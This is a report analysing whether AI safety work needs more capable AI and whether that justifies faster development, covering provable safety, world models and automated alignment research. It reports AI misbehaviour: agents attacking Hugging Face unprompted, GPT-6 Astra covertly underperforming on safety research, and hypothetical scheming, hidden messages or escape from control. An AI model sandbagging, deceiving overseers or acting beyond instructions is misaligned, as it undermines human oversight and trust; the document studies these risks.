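# Does AI safety need more capable AI, and does that justify building it faster?

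## The argument and the premises it rests on

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because AI systems pursue ends that nobody intended. Several of the field's methods use AI to do things like write proofs, run experiments or check the work of other AI systems. Some researchers and companies think existing systems are too weak for these jobs, and conclude that work on more capable AI should go faster. This report calls that reasoning the safety-needs argument.

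Suppose a developer announces that it will train a model much more capable than its current one, and gives safety as a reason. Its researchers use the current model to look for flaws in code that other AI systems write, but it misses too many, and the next one should miss fewer. A funder, regulator or prospective employee has to judge whether this is a good reason to train the new model, and whether it is a good reason to hurry.

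In this debate, capability means what an AI system can do, whether or not it does it safely. Capability work is research, engineering or spending that makes AI systems able to do more. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and the frontier models of 2023 are now far behind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A capable model can be misaligned. For example, it might be excellent at finding flaws in code but fail to report some of them because of a goal it picked up in training.

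The safety-needs argument mainly concerns three methods. Provable safety lets an AI system act only when a machine-checked proof shows it meets a safety requirement. Someone has to write a precise statement of the requirement (a specification) and a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions (a world model), and then find the proof. Doing all this by hand takes a great deal of work. Automated alignment research is alignment research that AI systems largely do themselves, from proposing ideas to interpreting the experiments. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people supervise AI whose work they cannot judge unaided. The developer with the flaw-finding model is making a claim about this third method.

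### The six premises

Let K stand for whatever capability the safety method lacks. In the example, K is the ability to find the flaws that the current model misses. To get from "our safety work needs K" to "we should build K faster", the developer needs all of the following:

1. A safety method needs K.
2. K is not yet available.
3. The proposed work brings K sooner than it would otherwise come.
4. K arrives before AI systems become too dangerous to use for this purpose.
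5. People will use K for safety, and on a sufficient scale.
6. The gain to safety outweighs the added danger, including the danger from how rivals react.

The developer's announcement covers the first premise and perhaps the second. Even the first is harder to establish than it looks, because a method can fail for reasons unrelated to capability. If the researchers cannot say what counts as a flaw, a stronger model will not solve that problem. The second premise fails if the current model could already find the flaws with better instructions or more computing time, or if another company already sells a model that can. The third is a claim about what would happen without the developer's work. If a competitor would release an equally good flaw-finder two months later, the gain to weigh is two months of better code review.

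The most useful idea on premise 4 is the "sweet spot" that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *AI for AI safety*, in which frontier systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have in place. He thinks it is unclear whether such a zone will exist, or whether developers would stay in it long enough to benefit. He also worries that AI will be able to automate capability work, and so speed up its own development, long before it can help much with safety work.

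Carlsmith lists inadequate investment as a separate worry, and it is the worry behind premise 5. Building K for safety does not commit anyone to using it for safety. A model that can find flaws in code can usually write code too, and its developer will have plenty of other uses for it, including work on the next model.

Premise 6 introduces two downsides. One is the capability externality, a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety work. The other is race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to move faster and take less care because others might win. Some proposals try to limit both through differential progress, which means speeding up protective technology relative to the dangerous technology it protects against. In *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, Greenblatt and Stastny propose getting AI to the point where it can fully automate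 safety work earlier relative to when it reaches more dangerous abilities. They accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. Their proposal is narrower than "train the next model sooner" and deserves a separate judgement.

The argument also needs its premises to be true together. If a reader gives each of the first five an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The number is only an illustration, and some of the premises can be partly true (a developer might put K to some safety use, though less than it promised). But once the work has made models stronger sooner, it has added danger, whether or not anyone then uses those models for safety.

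### Using capable AI and building it sooner

Premise 1 alone supports the fairly modest conclusion that capable AI, once it exists, should be used for safety. Some people reject even this. Carlsmith reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, held as of early 2024 that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans. Most of the field would accept the modest conclusion, but people who accept it often go on to conclude that AI should be built faster, without noticing that this is a further claim.

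The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes this slide most clearly in *Endgame safety for AGI*. He uses "endgame safety" for the safety work that people can do only when they are about to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities) or have just built it. For example, nobody can check such a system's source code for bugs before the code exists. Byrnes writes that everyone agrees this work matters, and that some people infer that the endgame should come as soon as possible. He answers that it will come anyway, and researchers can do the work then. Bringing it forward by some number of years, he argues, is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for those years and then get back to work, which is plainly worse than having them work throughout.

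A commenter objected that hardly anyone believes the argument in that form, and Byrnes moved a stronger version from a footnote into his main text. In the stronger version, endgame safety is the main thing that matters, it is more likely to succeed if it happens sooner, and so it should happen sooner. The usual reason for the middle step is that computing power accumulates while capability work is paused, so progress is more abrupt when it resumes and leaves less time for safety. Byrnes rejects the first step because he sees many useful safety problems that people can work on now. He also finds the middle step fragile because it depends on guessing which bottlenecks will limit progress, and in what order. Either way, the stronger version needs a reason why sooner is better than later, and the fact that a safety method needs K is not one.

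Let *t*<sub>K</sub> be the date when K arrives and *t*<sub>D</sub> the date when systems arrive that are too dangerous to use. The time available for using K safely is *t*<sub>D</sub> − *t*<sub>K</sub>. Moving only *t*<sub>K</sub> a year earlier adds a year to this time, but moving both dates a year earlier adds nothing and leaves people one year less to prepare by other means. At first glance, training a generally stronger model looks more like moving both dates, so a developer who claims that it moves only *t*<sub>K</sub> should explain why.

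Carlsmith's position shows that one can support using AI for safety work without supporting faster AI development. He thinks giving up on AI labour for alignment would be extremely foolish, but he treats the sweet spot as a natural place to slow down, because the time gained can go into AI-driven safety work. He acknowledges the risk, saying that a plan to race to the brink and brake at the last moment justifiably invites scepticism about whether anyone will brake. His later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment research, it still matters how much time they have to do it.

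*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that readers should demand very strong proof that capability work is justified. Money and prestige reward that work, and any one group can go ahead without the consent of the rest, so some groups will talk themselves into it on weak arguments. A commenter replied that alignment researchers often have the opposite incentives, since many of them feel real discomfort, and some social pressure, about contributing to capabilities. That seems a fair point about academic or nonprofit researchers, but it applies much less to a company that sells the model in question.

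### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan counted on AI systems to help with alignment research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the fullest early statement by a laboratory that safety research needs frontier models in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and called this need a major reason for its existence. The company accepted that safety research might in principle go well on smaller models, but did not think this was true in practice, because large models differ in kind from small ones and the differences sometimes appear suddenly and unpredictably.

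The company gave four further reasons. Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and be hard or impossible to work on without them. Some safety methods only work on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from an AI's feedback based on written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Researchers also need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow. And if large future models turn out to be very dangerous, the company expected that compelling evidence of the danger could come only from work with large models. It added in a footnote that access to another company's model through its public interface would not be enough, because some of the research requires developing models in-house.

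All of this bears on premise 1. It is a case for giving safety researchers frontier models, which is different from advancing the frontier faster. Researchers could test debate, or compare models of different sizes, on the best systems of 2023. The argument about near-human-level systems concerns models that did not yet exist, but it leaves open whether anyone should hurry to build them. Some of Anthropic's own safety research did not need frontier models. For example, it planned to study deception by deliberately training small models that could do little harm to be deceptive, and it said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

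The company stated its reservations about speed explicitly. It said it had to do all it could to keep research done for safety from speeding up the release of dangerous technologies. It generally did not publish its capability work, to avoid speeding up progress. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it publicly, and began deploying Claude only once the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. It wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries. It also planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they could meet safety standards. It weighed these reservations against the risk of too much caution, which would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. It called the choice a balancing act but did not estimate either side, so premise 6 rested on the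 company's judgement.

Anthropic has since restated the view with more emphasis on competition between developers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones "would lose their ability to do safety research". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company mainly cited this kind of collective action problem to justify rewriting the policy in February 2026. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did.

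"Lose" is probably too strong a word. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that a developer who drops out of the race can continue doing safety research, and would likely have more resources free for it. But the developer would fall behind the frontier. How much that would hurt its safety research depends on how much such research needs the latest models, which is the question in premise 1.

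Amodei, the company's chief executive, has changed his advice on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of how fast AI had begun to help build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He still accepts premise 1 but has in effect dropped premise 2, since there is already enough to study, and his conclusion has changed from "keep going" to "slow down".

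Amodei (2026) still wants Anthropic to stay near the front because, he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a careful company can pull the rest of the industry towards better practices, and can do so more strongly when it leads. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and that it is not worthwhile if the practices are inadequate. Anthropic did act on the new advice by delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It said it would wait longer if safety progress by then fell short. The same report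 cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Which check tests which premise

Testing premise 1, that the method needs K, means finding which of the method's steps fail for lack of capability and which fail for some other reason. The answer differs between provable safety, automated alignment research and scalable oversight. The same exercise tests premise 4, on timing. An AI strong enough to do alignment research may produce work that nobody can check, and a stronger supervisor may gain no advantage if the AI it supervises has also become stronger.

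To test premise 2, we can ask whether the capability already exists, and to test premise 3, whether it is coming anyway. Premise 5 depends on what developers have done with the capability they already have, and on whether the safety gains they report are real. Some of those reported gains will be safety-washing, which means presenting capability gains or ordinary commercial work as progress on safety. Premise 6 depends on whether the work speeds up safety more than danger, and on what rivals will do once they see it.

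## Provable safety: which steps need stronger AI

Provable safety has steps besides finding proofs, and stronger AI helps a great deal with some of them and hardly at all with the rest. Premise 1 still looks easier to accept for this method than for the other two, because people write formal proofs so slowly.

### How the scheme works

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early and very ambitious case for the approach. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control over AI that may be both smarter than people and hostile, because no system can do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is. Both then joined a larger group that worked out a general framework, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call guaranteed safe AI. (Dalrymple was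 at ARIA, a British research agency that has since redirected its Safeguarded AI programme.)

Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. The scheme would then work roughly like this:

1. People write the specification. It might say that no power line may ever carry more current than its rating allows.
2. People build the world model, which describes how the currents change when a switch opens, a power station fails or demand rises.
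3. The AI proposes an action, such as opening a switch, and supplies a proof that the action keeps to the specification if the world model is right.
4. A small program that people trust, the checker, goes through the proof line by line.
5. A gatekeeper sends the command to the grid only if the checker accepts the proof. Otherwise a simpler backup controller takes over.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some weaker guarantees, such as a proof that the chance of breaking the specification stays below a stated number. They allow any internal design for the AI because the gatekeeper checks only its outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro go further. They want powerful systems to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will meet the specification, and they want hardware that refuses to run anything else. They expect that these systems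 will generally not be neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI models, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Their approach therefore needs an extra step, turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary code.

Tegmark and Omohundro leave the specification to people, with help from AI, and call writing the code and proving it correct "the two really hard steps". Their critics think the hard parts are the specification and the world model. Stronger AI would remove the main obstacle to provable safety if Tegmark and Omohundro are right, but if their critics are right, most of the difficulty will remain after AI has learned to find proofs.

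### Finding proofs and checking them

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With two symbols, there are 2<sup>40</sup> strings of length 40, or about 1.1 trillion. If someone guesses a useful halfway statement, the search may reduce to two proofs of length 20, which leaves 2<sup>20</sup> + 2<sup>20</sup> strings, or about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro use this kind of arithmetic to explain why language models should be good at finding proofs, since a model that splits a problem into sensible parts avoids most of the search. Checking a finished proof is far easier, and they cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

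Because of this difference, people can use an AI they do not trust. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model hallucinates nonsense while writing proofs, because the checker will reject it and force the model to try again. The same should be true of a model that is trying to deceive people. Step 3 relies very little on the AI's alignment, which makes it an unusually good use for powerful AI.

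The approach does rely on alignment a little. Several actions may satisfy the specification, and a misaligned AI could choose among them for its own reasons or hide a message in its choice. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), suggests also requiring a proof that the proposed answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit of information. But many practical problems have more than one good answer, and Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, accepts that people might have to settle for a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry.

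AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023. In the 2025 vericoding benchmark, language models were given a formal specification and had to write a program together with a proof that the program meets it. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny automates part of the proof and needs hints from the user, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of the argument, which probably explains some of the gap.

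The most impressive results since then have been in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof ran to 13 million lines and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians already had a proof from the 1990s, so Claude's task was to put known mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Soon after, in October 2026, OpenAI's models proved a new result, the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean a day later.

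In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean long. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who said he did not understand it yet but that the computer is "way pickier than I am". Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. Provable safety also requires people to rely on a result because a checker has accepted it, perhaps long before anyone understands why it is true.

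The results on software are closer to the intended use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries, or collections of reusable code. Developers often test libraries by fuzzing, in which a tool generates huge numbers of inputs to see whether any causes a crash. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that the test programs cannot crash on any input up to a set size. The limit was 64 megabytes and the proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to *Anthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (2026) on the Russian technology site OpenNET. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

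For comparison, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage, because the seL4 proof shows that the code meets its specification, while most of the new proofs show only that a program will not crash. In one case, though, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. Even allowing for the weaker proofs, the saving in human labour is enormous.

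The proofs also rest on narrow assumptions. They cover 239 entry points into the libraries, in single-threaded programs for one family of chips, running in a simplified model of Linux, as the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. None of these results, in mathematics or software, proves how a frontier model will behave in the world. They still matter for safety. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted provable cybersecurity early on, partly to stop outsiders from stealing powerful AI systems, and software without exploitable bugs would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to break into computer systems. But a developer who cites these results as evidence that it can soon prove its own models safe is claiming much more than they show.

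For proof search, then, premise 1 holds but premise 2 is doubtful, because much of K has already arrived. A developer who wants more of it also has to explain why the model should be general. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only from mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world. Such an agent would bring *t*<sub>K</sub> forward without changing *t*<sub>D</sub> much. In practice, Anthropic got its results from Claude, a general model, and the company opens its account of the 123 libraries by noting that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs.

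Stronger AI would do little to improve the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro let AI write the code and the proof but explicitly forbid it to write the checker, because everything else depends on the checker being correct. Even a respected checker can have bugs. According to a short item in Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026), a bug in the core of Lean briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, in summer 2026. An obvious remedy is to run a second checker written by someone else, which does not require a better model.

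The gatekeeper mostly needs hardware and laws. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, governments would require all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a valid proof. AI could help engineers design tamper-proof chips, but it would not get the law passed or replace the chips already in use. Andrew Dickson, who wrote a detailed critique of provable safety in 2024, asks how anyone could tell whether a particular machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also have to trust the hardware.

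### Turning a network's knowledge into code

Tegmark and Omohundro are most worried about timing in the extra job they take on, getting verifiable code out of a neural network. They see two ways to do it. In the first, the AI writes the code itself. Current models write a lot of good code, but this plan needs an AI to write down explicitly everything it knows how to do, which is harder. People can sometimes do this. A physicist can write down how objects fall, for instance, though most of us could not write down how we recognise a friend's face.

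Tegmark and Omohundro, who advocate this method, suspect that an AI might need to be at least at AGI level to put all of its own knowledge into code, because humans are the only species that does this fairly well. They acknowledge that some researchers think it will already be too late by then. If AGI is needed, premise 4 fails, because K would arrive no earlier than the systems it was supposed to make safe.

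Their alternative is to give the job to a different AI with full access to the inside of the trained network, an approach called automated interpretability. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network do and how they produce its behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that interpretability tools will eventually extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as verified code. In 2023 they called progress in the field remarkable and expected another leap once powerful AI took over the work.

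Three years later, two leading teams have moved away from the ambitious version of that goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favours research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult. The team also has urgent work because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and because it has to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

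The change of priorities does not show that the original goal is impossible, since both teams may have found better uses for their time. But the teams have access to some of the strongest models in the world, and those models became far more capable over the same period. If more capability were all they needed, we might have expected them to become more ambitious about full understanding. I think this is modest evidence that converting networks into verified code needs ideas that nobody has yet, and that waiting for a stronger model is a poor plan for getting them.

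The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues largely avoids the problem because it leaves the neural network as it is and checks each output. But the proof then has to cover what the output will do in the world, so it depends more on the world model.

Tegmark does not argue for building AI faster, even though some of this work needs more capable AI. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. His 2023 paper with Omohundro lists limiting the pace of frontier AI as a possible benefit of provable controls on AI chips.

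### Writing the specification

It is easy to prove the wrong thing. The blog kirancodes describes a compression program with a proof, checked in Lean, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. The theorem covers only files that the program itself has compressed, so it doesn't establish what happens when the decompressor receives a corrupted file or one that an attacker has built by hand.

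The gap is much wider for goals like "do not harm people". Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers can use an easier measure that usually correlates with harm, but an AI that strongly optimizes for the measure may find advice that satisfies it and is still harmful. This problem, known as Goodhart's law, gets worse as the AI gets better at finding such cases, so a specification that is good enough for a weak system may be useless for a strong one.

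The same paper argues that AI progress will also make specifications easier to write. AI systems could suggest them, criticise them, or look for cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. Some evidence for this now comes from software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. The model Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty code and had to find an input that made the program behave differently before and after the repair. In half of the trials, the researchers also told it the rule.

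When the model had to work out the rule for itself, writing informal correctness proofs led it to 8 of the 21 bugs. When it knew the rule, the same technique led it to all 21. Ordinary code review by the model went from 11 to 20. In other words, the missing specification accounted for nearly all of the failures, at least with these two techniques. (An informal proof is an argument in ordinary language, which no checker has examined.)

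The researchers then ran the code review without the rules on nine models of different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this difference comes from memory, since the newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the scores were 0, 1 and 5. Stronger models seem to be better at inferring what a program is supposed to do, though the improvement is smaller when the recalled bugs are excluded.

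This supports premise 1, but only for specifications that can be inferred from existing software. The rule a piece of software should follow is often implicit in its code, but a chatbot's code does not contain a definition of harm. Untrusted AI is safe to use for proofs because a 300-line program can check them, but no such program can check whether a specification matches what people meant. If an AI writes the specification, someone has to read and understand it or else trust the AI.

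Companies that sell verification face the same limit. In *Cyber Defence* (2026), Cade Metz reports on several start-ups that want AI to prove software free of bugs, including one co-founded by Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the framework paper. Metz writes that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. Kleppmann also expects that, as proof becomes automatic, writing the specification will become the hard part, although he thinks it is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

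### Modelling the world

Even a correct proof that an AI will meet the right specification is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound in a footnote. Suppose that the world model has a chance of at most *e* of being wrong at each step, whatever happened earlier, and that a proof shows the AI will keep to the specification for *n* steps if the model is right. The model is then right at all *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the AI keeps to the specification in the real world with at least this probability.

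| Chance of a model error per step (*e*) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes. A model that is right 99.9% of the time supports a guarantee of only 37% over those 17 minutes. Better proof search does not change any number in the table, because the calculation already assumes a perfect proof.

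The true probability may be higher, since an error in the model will not always lead to harm. But *e* has to cover the worst case, including actions that a clever AI chooses because the model is wrong about them. The stronger the AI, the harder it is to justify a small value of *e*.

Shorter runs help less than they appear to in the table. The framework paper proposes deploying a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. A run of 100 steps at *e* = 0.001 comes with a 90% guarantee, but over ten such runs in a row the guarantee falls to 37%, unless something catches the model's errors in between. For this reason the paper also recommends monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a backup controller for when the two disagree. These are sensible engineering measures, and most do not depend on more capable AI.

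In his critique of provable safety, Dickson accepts that AI will help with finding proofs, but argues that the greatest challenges come earlier, in modelling and specification. His fourth challenge is that AI will not help much with those until it is too late. He takes an AGI to be roughly a human expert in software form. Human experts have already spent something like millions of hours modelling physics and biology, and they are still far from the models that provable safety would need. He sees no strong reason to think that many more experts, even artificial ones, would close the gap soon. Major help would then come only with superintelligence, if at all, which would be too late for provable safety to help make superintelligence safe.

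The part of this argument that relies on a long record of human failure is weaker evidence about what AI can do than it seemed in 2024. Generations of experts failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis before a mathematician did it with an AI that nobody would call a superintelligence. But that proof didn't depend on measurements. Dickson points out that a model of the human body also needs data about actual bodies, and that a multi-year project at Google to map one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Better reasoning can get more out of such data, but someone still has to collect it.

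Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions from them. He thought engineers should design systems that people can verify, rather than try to verify whatever systems happen to exist. He also denied that a guarantee requires a full simulation. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring has a constant total energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², where *m* is the weight's mass, *v* its speed, *x* its distance from its resting point and *k* the spring's stiffness. This proves that the weight can never get further than √(2*E*/*k*) from the resting point, without calculating its position at any moment. Omohundro conceded that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but thought that people could still prove limits on it.

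The clearest test of these positions is a DNA-making machine that a terrorist might use to build a virus. Dickson thinks the only way to predict precisely whether a new virus is harmful is to simulate it in a human body for years, and notes that in 2022 leading researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro would have a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences, so the machine only has to check the list. Ammann takes a position in between, arguing that to guarantee a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to model whether any of its proteins can interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in.

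Ammann's proposal is an example of what she calls sound overapproximation. The model may be vague as long as it is never wrong. For instance, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not the exact temperature. A cautious model also rules out harmless things, and she accepts that hers would block some useful gene therapies. She also says the full system she has in mind is beyond current capabilities, so stronger AI might help here. Omohundro's list needs almost none, because it doesn't involve judging new sequences at all.

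Ammann replies to Dickson's fourth challenge that AI can help with modelling before AGI arrives. She expects AI modelling assistants to work much as coding assistants already do, suggesting parts of a model, proposing changes and producing counterexamples that reveal mistakes. She does not want to automate the whole job, because errors or deliberate sabotage by the AI could then enter the model unnoticed. She would prefer narrow AI systems whose work human experts can audit. If she is right, the case for a generally stronger frontier model is weaker than the safety-needs argument requires, because the main need would be for assistants that people could build with existing techniques and enough experts to check their work.

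I think Ammann has the stronger argument where the science is already good, as it is for electricity grids and supply chains, the areas where she recommends the approach. She does not think it suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, given that the method is supposed to contain AI that can exploit that psychology. Another commenter thought most of the plan would need AI so capable that the plan would no longer matter, but made a partial exception for software security.

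For the open-ended cases, Dalrymple and colleagues argue in the framework paper that many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could not do without predicting the world well. So if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a fair answer to the objection that such models cannot exist. But it also suggests that the ability to build them may arrive at about the same time as the AI they are supposed to contain, which would leave *t*<sub>D</sub> − *t*<sub>K</sub> close to zero.

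## Automated alignment research: can stronger AI do the work and can anyone check it?

A proof checker can reject bad work from an untrusted AI, but most alignment research has no such checker. If an AI runs experiments and concludes that its successor will be honest, someone has to decide whether the experiments support that conclusion. A more capable model may do more of the research without making it easier to evaluate.

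### From the 2022 plan to an automated researcher

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Jan Leike co-wrote, gave an early version of the plan. The company expected it to be very difficult to find an alignment method that keeps working however capable AI becomes, so it set the more modest goal of building an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Human researchers would increasingly review the system's work and do less research of their own.

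Leike called such a system a minimum viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Carlsmith's target, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is AI labour that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks this is the right target because it can't be harder to reach than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the human-level researcher and use it to help with the remaining work.

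Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the intended loop in order to criticise it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In their version it goes roughly like this:

1. People align a modest system, Agent 0, and confirm that it is not scheming, which here means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Agent 0 and human researchers work out how to align a somewhat more capable system, Agent 1.
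3. They combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the team working on Agent 2.

The loop then repeats, and the AI systems do a larger share of the research each time. The hope is that each step is small enough for Agent *N* to solve the problems that Agent *N* + 1 raises.

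In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve alignment for superintelligence by mid-2027, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. The share matters because the work left to humans limits the speedup. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it almost instantly, researchers can get through at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as much, which is 100 times as much when *a* is 99%. But if checking the AI's work takes up a tenth of researchers' current effort and can't be automated, the limit is ten times as much, even with a far more capable AI.

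Leike also divided the work into two kinds. One looks like ordinary machine learning engineering, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The other includes deciding which experiments would improve oversight, or what to do next after finishing a paper. He expected the field to automate the engineering anyway, and thought people trying to speed up alignment in particular should work on automating the decisions.

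OpenAI's current goal is broader. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a researcher could also do capability work, so building one would not by itself give alignment research an advantage.

### Whether help comes before danger

In its original plan, OpenAI pointed out the main problem with timing, which is that models able to speed up alignment research meaningfully might be no easier to align than AGI. In that case, the least capable models that can help would already be too dangerous without proper alignment. OpenAI would then get little help from its own systems, and Premise 4 would fail.

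The company's reasons for optimism in 2022 have since weakened. It thought that alignment research would need only fairly narrow systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields, that language models did not pursue goals of their own by default, and that they could do the work without unrestricted internet access. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent built on a general-purpose commercial model six days to work alone, with full access to a computer and the open web.

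Leike answered in 2023 that developers can test a system for dangerous skills and compare these with how much the system helps. Knowing a great many facts is not especially frightening, he said, but being able to tell coherent lies or copy itself out of the company's computers is. He also thought the AI could work on small, well-defined tasks that don't require long-term goals. Filan objected that a large part of alignment research is working out what an aligned AI requires, which is hard to do one small task at a time. Leike replied that people could put the wider goals in the instructions, and could train the system by judging whether each research direction it proposed looked better than their own ideas. This training would work only as well as people can judge research directions.

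Carlsmith argues that an AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of top-level alignment research, because a rogue AI would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. So for at least some time before a loss of control, somebody will probably have AI that can do this research. The argument is reasonable, but that period could be very short. Even if an AI can do the research, people would still have to get it to do the work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when they were presented as safety research than when they were presented as capability research.

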